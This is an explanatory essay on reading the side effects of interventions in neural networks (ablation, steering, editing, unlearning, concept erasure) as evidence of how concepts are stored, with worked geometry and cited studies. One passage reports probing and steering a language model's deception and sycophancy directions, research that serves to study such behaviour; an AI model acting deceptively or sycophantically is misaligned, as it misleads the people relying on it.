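# Collateral damage as evidence of how AI models represent concepts

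## What side effects might reveal, and the ideas needed to read them

Artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from data. Nobody decides in advance how they will store what they learn, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards by examining a network's internals. One way is to change something inside a trained network and see what breaks. Such a change, called an intervention, usually breaks more than the researcher intended. Collateral damage is an unintended change in how the network handles concepts other than the target, which is the concept the intervention was meant to affect. An intervention's footprint is the full pattern of its side effects (which other concepts change, by how much and in which direction). Engineers mostly treat collateral damage as a defect, but it may also be evidence of how the network arranges its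 concepts.

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, for example, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Stable Diffusion v1.4, which makes pictures from text prompts, from drawing horses. One method, SalUn, retrains only the weights that matter most for the target concept. After SalUn was applied, a classifier found no horse in 95% of the pictures whose prompts asked for one. It recognised donkeys, ponies and other closely related concepts at 39% of its earlier rate, and unrelated controls, drawn from a list of cactus, jellyfish, melon and police car, at 92%. Inside the model, erasing "horse" disturbed the processing of pony, donkey and deer prompts more than that of castle and car prompts.

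One possible inference is that the model may store "donkey" in a form that overlaps with "horse", and store "castle" somewhere else. If this inference is sound, researchers could map a model's concepts by removing them one at a time and recording the damage in a table. The table would have a row for each concept removed, a column for each concept tested and the measured change in each cell.

The same experiment shows how this inference could go wrong. A more aggressive method, STEREO, removed the horse from every picture whose prompt asked for one, but closely related concepts appeared at only 15% of their earlier rate and unrelated controls at only 27%. Because the model and the target were the same as before, the extra damage reflects a rougher method rather than a closer link between concepts such as horse and cactus. Damage therefore depends on both how the model arranges concepts and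 how the method works, and a single row of a damage table can't separate the two.

Interpretability researchers have long suspected that entanglement, the degree to which two concepts or bodies of knowledge share structure inside a model, makes collateral damage worse. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran the first controlled test of this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using six small language models that differed in how much structure biology shared with other knowledge. Removing biology generally did less damage to other knowledge in the models where biology shared less structure with it. This supports the idea that shared structure increases damage, but reading a damage table requires inferring shared structure from damage, and damage can have other causes.

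### Concepts as directions and as regions

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A list of a thousand numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. Every prompt produces a point in that space. Concept geometry is how the directions or regions that represent concepts are arranged there relative to one another.

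Each number in the list is a neuron, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Treating each neuron as one concept therefore mostly fails. The usual working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, which can run across many neurons at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each feature as having its own direction, and the activation vector as the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. A feature here is a direction that the model uses to represent some property of its input, though Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to every word.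 Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender were a direction.

Wang and colleagues instead treat each concept as a region. The region for "horse" is the set of all activations from prompts that produce a picture with a horse in it. To locate these regions, they ran the same fifty prompts for each concept, changing only the concept word, and compared the centres of the resulting clouds of activations by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Horse was 0.16 from pony and 0.33 from donkey, while castle was more than 0.65 from every animal. Regions suit concepts that blend into one another, since two regions can overlap by any fraction, but directions are easier to manipulate because removing one takes only simple arithmetic.

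The direction along which one layer writes "donkey" into the activations can differ from the readout, the direction along which later layers read it. Suppose that, in a made-up space of two dimensions, the network writes "horse" along (1, 0) and "donkey" along (0, 1), which are at right angles. A later layer reads "donkey" along (0.6, 0.8), multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A donkey alone gives a reading of 0.8, a horse alone gives 0.6, and the two together give 1.4. Deleting the first coordinate, which holds "horse", leaves the reading for a donkey alone at 0.8, but lowers the reading for the two together to 0.8 and the reading for a horse alone to 0. Removing "horse" therefore changes the reading of "donkey", but only in scenes that contain a horse. A researcher who had compared only the written directions would have predicted no effect.

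Concepts can overlap in different ways. Horse and donkey may share features, such as hooves, a mane or a field in the background, so removing the hooves feature harms both. They may also belong to a hierarchy, where a general feature such as "equine" applies to both animals and more specific features tell them apart. Or two concepts may overlap for reasons unrelated to their meaning, because the network doesn't have enough room to represent every concept separately.

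### When there are more features than dimensions

A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another. If the angles only need to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In superposition, a network uses this extra room to store more features than it has dimensions, with a slight overlap between them.

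Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their inputs were artificial lists of features, each one zero most of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compressed the list *x* into fewer hidden dimensions, *h* = *Wx*. The transpose of the same matrix read the features back out, and a ReLU set negative results to zero, giving *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *b* is a learned offset. They trained the network to reconstruct the list accurately, giving more weight to the more important features. Each feature's writing and reading directions were the same because one matrix did both jobs. In a later experiment, where the network had to compute something from the features and not just store them, they used separate matrices for writing and reading.

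With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network kept more features when they appeared less often. When they were nearly always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

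The explanation is a trade-off. Storing a feature improves the reconstruction, but if the directions *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ are not at right angles, feature *i* leaks into the reading of feature *j*. This adds roughly *I*ⱼ(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ)² to the loss, where *I*ⱼ is the importance of *j*. In a purely linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. With a ReLU it can, because if feature *i* pushes the reading of *j* below zero, the output is zero, which is correct as long as *j* is absent. Features in an opposite pair therefore disturb each other only when both appear at once, which seldom happens if features are rare.

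Deleting one feature can damage another that is unrelated in meaning. Elhage and colleagues studied a network with six features in three hidden dimensions. They divided the features into two bundles of three, and the features in a bundle always appeared together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals. Training tended to arrange the features as an octahedron, with one at each end of three perpendicular axes, and the two features on an axis came from different bundles. Deleting an axis to remove one feature would therefore also remove an unrelated feature, while the two that always appear with the target would survive because they lie on the other axes. Anyone who took damage as a sign of related meaning would wrongly link the target to a feature from the other bundle instead of those in its own.

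The octahedron fits a pattern across these experiments. Features that occurred together ended up at right angles when there was room and side by side when there was not. When they appeared often enough, they merged into a single direction. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. Geometry in these networks depends on the statistics of the data and on how crowded the space is, so two closely associated concepts may share a single direction or sit at right angles. Training settings matter as well. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, in toy models with a thousand features, weight decay, a routine training setting that usually pulls weights towards zero, is a good way to change the degree of superposition.

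It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that part of it was specific to their set-up. But the toy models do show that damage can occur between concepts that share no meaning, so an entry in a damage table is not enough to show that two concepts are related in meaning.

### Four ways to intervene

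Ablation removes a component, such as a direction, from a model's activations while the model runs. The simplest version sets the component to zero. As Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, another version sets it to its average value, because later layers may rely on its usual level.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In a case that Davies and Khakzar describe, researchers strengthened a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers where it normally would not.

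Editing changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact, for instance that Lionel Messi now plays for Inter Miami, not Paris Saint-Germain. The model should give the new answer even when the question is rephrased, and its answers about unrelated facts should not change.

Unlearning changes the weights so that the model loses a whole body of knowledge, the forget set, and keeps the rest, the retain set. A common method is to train the model to do worse on texts from the forget set while still training it to do well on texts from the retain set. Erasing "horse" with SalUn was an example of unlearning.

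Researchers can switch off ablation and steering to recover the original model, whereas editing and unlearning change the model's weights. Because the same weights serve many purposes, changing them can cause damage in ways that have little to do with where the model represented the concepts beforehand.

### What an intervention adds to observation

Researchers can study concept geometry without altering the model. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. If a probe can distinguish nouns from verbs, the activations contain that information, but the rest of the network may not depend on it. An intervention can test whether it does.

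In *Amnesic Probing* (2020; journal version 2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this difference to build a method that judges a concept by what fails when it is removed. They worked with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For a given grammatical property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they used BERT to predict words from the altered activations.

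For parts of speech, the probe and the intervention agreed. The probe was right 92% of the time, and erasing the property cut BERT's word accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the loss came from which directions were removed, not how many. For the beginnings of phrases, the probe scored 85%, against 59% for guessing, but erasing the property left word accuracy at 94%. This shows that a probe can find information that word prediction doesn't depend on at that point in the network. Across all six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and damage was close to zero, though six is a small number for a correlation.

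Elazar and colleagues measured one outcome, word prediction, for each property they erased. A damage table measures many. Erasing a property may also erase others that go along with it, as a word's position in the sentence goes along with its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues treated this as contamination. To check for it, they supplied the model with the erased labels, retrained the part of the model after the erasure, and tested whether performance recovered, which it did for most properties. In a damage table, the loss of the accompanying properties is the result of interest, because the aim is to learn which concepts share directions.

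Davies and Khakzar point out that a more powerful intervention may remove its target more completely but do more harm to the model's representations in general. They also note that when removing property A and removing property B have the same effect on behaviour, the experiment can't show which of the two the model relied on.

Research on model editing uses the term "ripple effects" in two nearly opposite senses. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the further changes that a new fact logically requires. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. These effects are desirable, and the editing methods the paper tested often failed to produce them. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024)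 uses the term for unwanted side effects, which is close to collateral damage as defined here. It traces them mainly to correlations in the model's latent space, the space of its internal activations. After an edit, a researcher therefore has to separate the changes that follow from the new fact from those that do not, and only the second kind counts as damage.

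## Stating in advance what each arrangement of concepts predicts

Researchers can easily explain almost any footprint after the fact, whether by shared features, a shortage of room or separate storage. They can use a result to choose between these explanations only if they worked out beforehand what each one predicts and where the predictions differ.

The predictions concern the damage table, in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the percentage of its earlier score that concept *j* loses when the researcher removes concept *i*. A negative figure means that the score rose. On the diagonal, where the removed concept and the tested concept are the same, the figure should be close to 100%, or the intervention has failed. For the SalUn experiment of Wang and colleagues, the "horse" row would hold 61% for donkeys, ponies and other close relatives, and 8% for the unrelated controls.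 To find out whether removing "donkey" also damages "horse", the researcher needs a second intervention to fill the cell in the "donkey" row and the "horse" column.

Four arrangements of concepts lead to different patterns:

| Arrangement | Damage to related concepts | Damage to unrelated concepts | Damage in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Large | Little or none | About equal |
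| Hierarchy | Large when the general concept goes | Little or none | Small: removing a specific concept mostly spares the general one |
| Superposition | Small | Small, scattered over many concepts | About equal |
| Separate storage | None | None | None |

A real model probably mixes all four arrangements. The row for superposition assumes that features occur independently, but in real data they rarely do.

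### Removing one direction

For ablation, the size of the damage follows from a short calculation. Let *h* be the activation vector at some layer, and *v* the direction to remove, with length 1. The dot product *v*·*h* (multiply matching entries and add the results) measures how much of *h* lies along *v*. Ablation subtracts exactly that part:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*

A later layer picks up some other concept by taking the dot product of the activations with a readout *r*. After the ablation it gets

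*r*·*h*′ = *r*·*h* − (*v*·*h*)(*r*·*v*)

So the change in the reading equals the amount of the removed direction in the input multiplied by how strongly the readout relies on that direction. If either is zero, the reading doesn't change.

Suppose a model's earlier layers write "horse" along (1, 0) and "donkey" along (0.8, 0.6), and its later layers read each concept along the direction it was written on. Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. When only a donkey is present, the donkey reading is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. Ablating "horse" deletes the first coordinate and leaves (0, 0.6), so the reading drops to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The loss is 0.64, the square of the cosine. This relation holds whenever the tested concept appears alone and is written and read along the same direction.

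The later layers could instead read "donkey" along (0, 1.667). The intact reading is still 1, because 0.6 × 1.667 = 1. But this readout is at right angles to "horse" and ignores the first coordinate, so deleting that coordinate does not change the reading. The same two feature directions can therefore give 64% damage or none, depending on how later layers read them. Training a network to tell the two animals apart would favour the second readout, because it registers a horse alone as zero, while the first registers it as 0.8 of a donkey. Concepts that the network often has to distinguish may therefore show less damage than their overlap suggests.

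Readouts can even make two concepts of equal rank look like a hierarchy. If the network reads "horse" along (1, 0) and "donkey" along (0, 1.667), removing "donkey" reduces the "horse" readout by 64%, while removing "horse" leaves the "donkey" readout unchanged. The table would then show damage in only one direction.

Experiments on language models suggest that this is a practical concern. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares directions that detect a behaviour with directions that control it. For hallucination, one direction separated fake from real perfectly, but across four models its cosine with the direction that made the model refuse was only 0.12 to 0.20, close to a right angle. For output format, a single direction both detected and controlled the behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 pairings of model and concept in which a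 direction detected the concept well, yet adding it pushed the model the opposite way. These experiments don't measure *r* directly, because a researcher's detector is not the model's own readout. They still make it risky to assume that later layers use a concept along the direction where a classifier finds it.

### What the squared cosine hides

Even when reading and writing directions coincide, squaring the cosine discards its sign. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use a stylised example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in one plane, each 120 degrees from the other two. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Squaring the cosines gives this damage table:

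| Removed | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 100% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Paper | 25% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Scissors | 25% | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The table separates the two games correctly, but it makes heads and tails look like one concept because ablating an axis removes both of its ends, as with the octahedron of Elhage and colleagues. Steering would tell heads and tails apart, because adding the heads direction raises the reading for heads and lowers the reading for tails. It would raise both if the model stored them along one shared direction.

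A researcher also can't tell from the size of an entry in the table why the features overlap. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons. In incidental interference, a model reuses the same dimensions for subjects such as marine biology and abstract algebra because they almost never come up together. In structural interference, the overlap reflects a real relation, as when a model arranges the days of the week in a cycle.

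### Why superposition is hard to see

Crowding should produce small overlaps between unrelated concepts, and their size depends on the number of dimensions. In a space of *d* dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and any *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each squared cosine averages 1/*d*. Any fixed direction *v* can be one of those axes, so the expected squared cosine between *v* and a random direction is 1/*d*.

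The language model Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 dimensions. In a space that size, the squared cosine between two random directions averages about 0.00024. If unrelated concepts are arranged like random directions, removing one would weaken the reading of another by about 0.02%, which would hardly ever change the model's answer.

Training might arrange features with less overlap than chance would, but there is little room for improvement. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, cite Welch's lower bound on the average squared overlap in any set of directions. When features far outnumber the *d* dimensions, the bound is close to 1/*d*, so a random arrangement is already near the best possible on average. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* found a pattern consistent with this in the vectors that four families of open language models use to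 score each possible next word. In models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the vectors' mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*. These vectors represent output words, though, whereas a damage table usually tests more abstract concepts.

If a model stored a million concepts in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, removing one would slightly damage a great many others. The losses would add up to about 244 whole concepts, but a researcher who tested only twenty concepts would see no damage.

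The estimate also assumes that the removed concept is absent from the test input. If it is present at full strength, *v*·*h* is about 1, and the reading changes by roughly the cosine instead of its square. A typical cosine here is 1/64, so the change is about 1.6%. Its sign is random, so about half of the unrelated concepts would come out stronger. Averaging the signed changes over concepts would cancel most of the effect, so a test for superposition has to average their absolute values.

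Superposition is easier to detect when the researcher removes many directions at once. Ablating *k* perpendicular directions in a *d*-dimensional space removes an expected *k*/*d* of every unrelated concept, so ablating 410 directions out of 4,096 removes about 10% of each. This fits the small drop in accuracy Elazar and colleagues saw when they deleted random directions from BERT.

Large doses have a similar effect. Steering with *αv*, where *α* is the dose, shifts every other reading by *α*(*r*·*v*). With a cosine of 1/64, a dose of 10 moves an unrelated reading by 0.16, and a dose of 64 moves it by 1, so a concept that is absent from the input reads as fully present. Miller and colleagues prove a related bound on how far the actual output can differ from the output of an ideal intervention, which changes one feature and leaves all others alone. The part of the bound that depends on the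 intervention grows with the square of the dose times the sum of the squared overlaps between the target and all other features. The actual spill-over may be far below the bound.

They also tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. They trained four with different penalties on overlap between features, fitted the language model Gemma 2 2B to each, and then swapped features representing first names while the model solved arithmetic problems. In one example, "Mike" became "Aquaman" and the model still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. Heavier penalties made the effects of such swaps more isolated and did not reduce accuracy on a standard set of maths problems. This is evidence that less overlap means less damage, although refitting the model to each dictionary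 may have changed more than the overlap.

Small interference may also disappear before it reaches the output, because a ReLU with a negative offset removes slight positive interference as well as negative interference. As the dose rises, the damage could stay at zero for a while and then appear quite suddenly.

### When crowding looks like shared meaning

All these estimates treat unrelated features as randomly arranged. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied features that occur together as often as words do in real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages. They then trained a small network, with the same design as Elhage and colleagues' network, to compress and reconstruct each list of words.

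Because the words were correlated, overlap between their directions could help. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so some leakage from "December" into the reading of "Christmas" makes the reconstruction more accurate. With 200 hidden dimensions, the directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports and proper names. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers trained with weight decay. The directions for the names of the months formed a circle.

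In such a network, removing "December" would damage "Christmas" far more than it would damage "code". This matches the row for shared features, but the cause is a shortage of room combined with the statistics of the text. The two hypotheses become harder to distinguish here, since if a direction serves both words because they occur together, they in a sense share it. The damage can't support the stronger claim that the model has a separate "winter" feature on which both words depend. Comparing a narrow model with a wide one might help, because clusters caused by crowding should loosen as room grows. The two models would need the same training settings, given the result with weight decay.

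### Double dissociation and its limits

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades over a similar inference, from damage in the brain to the organisation of the mind. They start from single dissociations, in which a patient loses one ability and keeps another. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, explain why a single dissociation proves little. Someone with a damaged knee may be able to walk normally but not run. This shows only that running demands more of the knee, not that walking works without it.

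A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern, so that damage to A spares B and damage to B spares A. A difference in difficulty can't fully explain this, since each patient keeps the ability the other has lost. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with reading disorders. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Researchers traditionally concluded that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

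In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut produced the same pattern in an artificial network with no such modules. The network learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, which Plaut represented as combinations of 98 features. One set of connections led from spelling towards meaning. Another looped from the meaning units through "clean-up" units and back, which moved a rough initial output towards a meaning the network had learned. Both routes processed both kinds of word, but concrete words relied more on the loop because they had more features, and abstract words relied more on the direct route. Cutting connections on the direct route therefore harmed mainly abstract words, while cutting connections in the loop harmed mainly concrete ones.

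Malharin and colleagues repeated the exercise with a simpler network that had no intermediate units. They trained ten copies from different starting points and made ten damaged versions of each, deleting between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually hurt abstract words more. But at every level of damage, some of the hundred networks showed the opposite, so the same kind of lesion in the same place could produce either deficit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* gives a statistical explanation for such reversals. In another network with a single mechanism, apparent double dissociations came from the two tails of a bell curve. To fill a cell of a damage table, a researcher therefore needs to repeat the removal and report the spread of results.

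Bullinaria disputes how much this proves. In small networks, a single unit can matter so much that removing it has extreme effects, and the apparent double dissociations became single ones in simulations with more units. That problem could apply to the network of Malharin and colleagues, which had 164 units, and it suggests that chance reversals will matter less in large models. It does not affect Plaut's main result, which Bullinaria accepts. Bullinaria and Plaut disagree only on whether to call the two damaged routes modules.

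Bullinaria also describes how a single system can produce a double dissociation that isn't due to chance. Suppose two tasks depend on the same resource, but as damage grows, one declines steadily while the other holds up at first and then collapses. Light damage hurts the first task more, and severe damage hurts the second more. Two patients with injuries of different severity would then appear to show a double dissociation. The same could happen in a damage table if the researcher removed one concept gently and another thoroughly, so researchers need to compare rows at several matched strengths.

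A full double dissociation, in which two mirror-image cells of a damage table are both zero, doesn't establish that the two concepts are stored separately. The horse and donkey directions in the example can produce one even though their cosine is 0.8. If the network reads "donkey" along (0, 1.667) and "horse" along (1, −1.333), each readout direction is perpendicular to the other concept's direction, so removing either concept leaves the other intact.

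The inference can also fail in a system that does have separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a case study in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically don't reveal its modules. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation isn't a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, and that each case should be judged on its merits and alongside other evidence.

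### Many geometries, one footprint

The ablation formula shows that a single cell doesn't determine the cosine between two concepts. Suppose the model writes "donkey" along (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with "horse", and reads it along (1.067, 0.45). The intact reading is 1, and ablating "horse" lowers it to 0.36, the same 64% loss as before. Taking the square root of 0.64 gives a cosine of 0.8, which is right for the earlier model but wrong for this one.

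Steering has the same gap. If a direction has no effect on later layers, adding it to a steering vector doesn't change the output. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this to prove that infinitely many vectors steer a model identically, as long as small changes to the activations have proportional effects. They also derived steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in two language models, each by two methods. The cosines between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet in every case, the two vectors' effects on the model's answers differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The effects would also be similar if both vectors barely affected the trait, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof.

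In the linear case, if removing a direction damages a tested concept more than a matched random removal does, the model was representing that concept partly along the removed direction, and later layers were relying on that part. This rules out fully separate storage at that layer. Zero damage rules out much less, since it shows only that either the concept had no part along that direction or later layers weren't relying on that part. The pattern across a whole table is more informative than any single cell, because clustered, scattered and one-way damage each make some arrangements less likely, even if none of them singles out one. To work out the angle between two concepts from the damage, a researcher also has to measure the readout.

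## Removing or adding a direction while the model runs

The ablation formula requires a known direction, but in practice researchers estimate the direction from examples. They then choose how to erase it or how strongly to add it. Each choice can change the collateral damage, even though the model stays the same.

### Estimating the direction

To estimate a concept's direction, researchers usually start with two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without. The simplest estimate is the difference of means, found by averaging the activations in each set and subtracting one average from the other. Alternatively, they train a classifier, often by logistic regression, to tell the sets apart, and use the direction along which its score rises fastest.

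Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tried both methods on three behaviours of Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, they gave the model the same unfinished true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, so the statement's own contribution cancelled out in the subtraction. When the examples are less closely matched, the difference of means also includes anything else that differs on average, such as the fields where horses tend to stand.

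Training a classifier can give a very different direction. Suppose the model that writes "horse" along (1, 0) and "donkey" along (0.8, 0.6) sees horses equally often with and without donkeys. The difference of means for "donkey" is then (0.8, 0.6), the direction the model uses. But the first coordinate also varies with whether a horse is present, so a classifier separates the examples best along (0, 1). *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, describes this weakness of logistic regression. Its difference-of-means directions classified statements about as well as those from logistic regression and had more influence on the models' outputs.

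Bajwa and Poesio found that neither the classifier's direction nor the difference of means was consistently better. The classifier's direction was better at detecting deception and awareness of high stakes, while the difference of means was better at steering them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, partly because of the examples the researchers used.

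The choice of which direction to ablate can decide the result in a damage table. If later layers read "horse" along (1, 0), ablating (0.8, 0.6) to remove "donkey" reduces the "horse" reading by 64%, while ablating (0, 1) instead leaves it unchanged.

### Choosing an eraser

However, ablating (0, 1) doesn't fully remove "donkey". The first coordinate still tends to be higher when a donkey is present, so a second classifier can partly detect donkeys. The repeated projection that Elazar and colleagues used would therefore delete the first coordinate too, which would remove "horse" completely.

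To erase the grammatical relations between words in BERT, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from its 768-dimensional activations. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12%. So little of the activation was left that the experiment provides almost no evidence about grammar.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced an eraser that makes the smallest change that will do the job. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept exactly when the activations have the same average for every value of the concept. An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal. For a concept with two values, the method reduces to

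*h*′ = *h* − (*q*·(*h* − *μ*))*δ*

Here *δ* is the difference of means, *μ* is the overall average, and *q* is the vector used to measure how much of the concept is present. The vector *q* equals Σ⁻¹*δ* divided by *δ*·Σ⁻¹*δ*, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. LEACE thus measures the concept along a direction like the classifier's and subtracts along the difference of means.

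In the donkey example, *q* is (0, 1.667). LEACE sets the amount of "donkey" to its average in every input and does not change the amount of "horse", so a horse still raises the "horse" reading by as much as before. For the same model and pair of concepts, the damage to "horse" is therefore 64% with ablation of the difference of means, 100% with repeated projection and zero with LEACE.

If horses and donkeys often appear together in the examples, the difference of means for "donkey" includes some "horse". By the formula, LEACE then removes the part of "horse" that can be predicted from "donkey". In this simple case, its collateral damage depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on the angle between their directions. (When features outnumber dimensions, *q* can't isolate one feature perfectly, so overlap between directions also has some effect.) LEACE is the better choice for removing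 a concept cleanly, but plain ablation may tell a researcher more about the angles, because LEACE is designed to suppress the damage that would reveal them.

Correlation can also make clean erasure impossible. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals the grammatical number, so removing all information about number also removes the information about which verb was chosen. They also tested LEACE on several concepts in versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, correcting for such correlations. On a scale where 1 is ideal, it averaged 0.64 for removing the concept and 0.77 for preserving other information.

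The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most for a concept. *LEACE* describes an experiment that erased information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17. The largest effect on word prediction came at layer 6 of 12 with repeated projection, but at layer 11 with LEACE, whose effect was mild until layer 8. The later peak is more credible because deleting hundreds of dimensions does harm unrelated to parts of speech.

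In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the original BERT experiments with three erasers. The simplest, mean projection, removes one difference-of-means direction for each value of the property. The table gives word accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

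| Eraser | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

For two of the three properties, repeated projection did less damage than random deletion, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The gentler erasers did, but the effects were much smaller. The loss from erasing coarse parts of speech was 32 points in the original experiment, 21 in the repeat with the same method and 4 with LEACE.

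The methods also differed in which words they damaged. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech, all three methods lowered accuracy on conjunctions by at least 60 points and on determiners, such as "the", by at least 68. Repeated projection also lowered accuracy on particles by 44 points and on nouns by 16, whereas mean projection lowered it by 0 and 5. The damage to conjunctions and determiners therefore probably reflects how BERT uses parts of speech, while most of the damage repeated projection did to particles and nouns came from the method itself.

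### What a random direction controls for

The usual control for an erasure, used by Elazar and colleagues, is a random projection that deletes the same number of dimensions. *LEACE* used a new random subspace for each batch of text and averaged the results. In Llama 7B, random erasure at every layer left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte, while erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised it to 1.73.

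An older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing words by their frequency alone. Comparing the erasers revealed that the older one was doing extra damage. Random erasure could not have revealed this, because it was harmless at that rank.

Averaging over many random draws also matters. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns against relying on a single draw. In its experiments, a model with all but three random directions deleted sometimes performed as well as before, and sometimes far worse.

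*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out a more basic limit of using random directions as a control. A few random directions capture only a tiny share of an activation's squared length, while the directions the study removed captured much more. If removing those directions does more harm than removing random ones, it may be because they represent a particular concept or just because the model uses them heavily. A fairer control would remove other directions that the model uses equally heavily, but the study did not run one. A damage table partly makes up for the missing control, because each of its other rows shows the effect of removing a direction that the model does use.

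Steering experiments need the same control because adding a random direction can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour of the language model OLMo by 6.6 percentage points at one high dose and 7.8 at another. The intended directions moved it 18 to 34 points further than the random one, but a side effect of seven points would have been weak evidence, since the random direction had about the same effect.

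### Steering 67 behaviours

Adding too much of a direction damages the model's output in general, including the behaviour it was meant to produce. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the steering strength, the intended behaviour first grew and then declined, while coherence fell steadily. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 across all their trials, compared with about 88 when they asked the model for the behaviour instead of steering it.

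Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, express this general harm as a single number. If steering changes the activation by Δ, the total damage is the average of (*f*·Δ)² over the directions *f* of all the other features. Nobody has a complete list of features, so they estimate the average from how the model's activations vary on ordinary text. In Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation between this total and accuracy on six benchmarks was below −0.9. This suggests that the total tracks real damage, but it can't show which concepts were affected.

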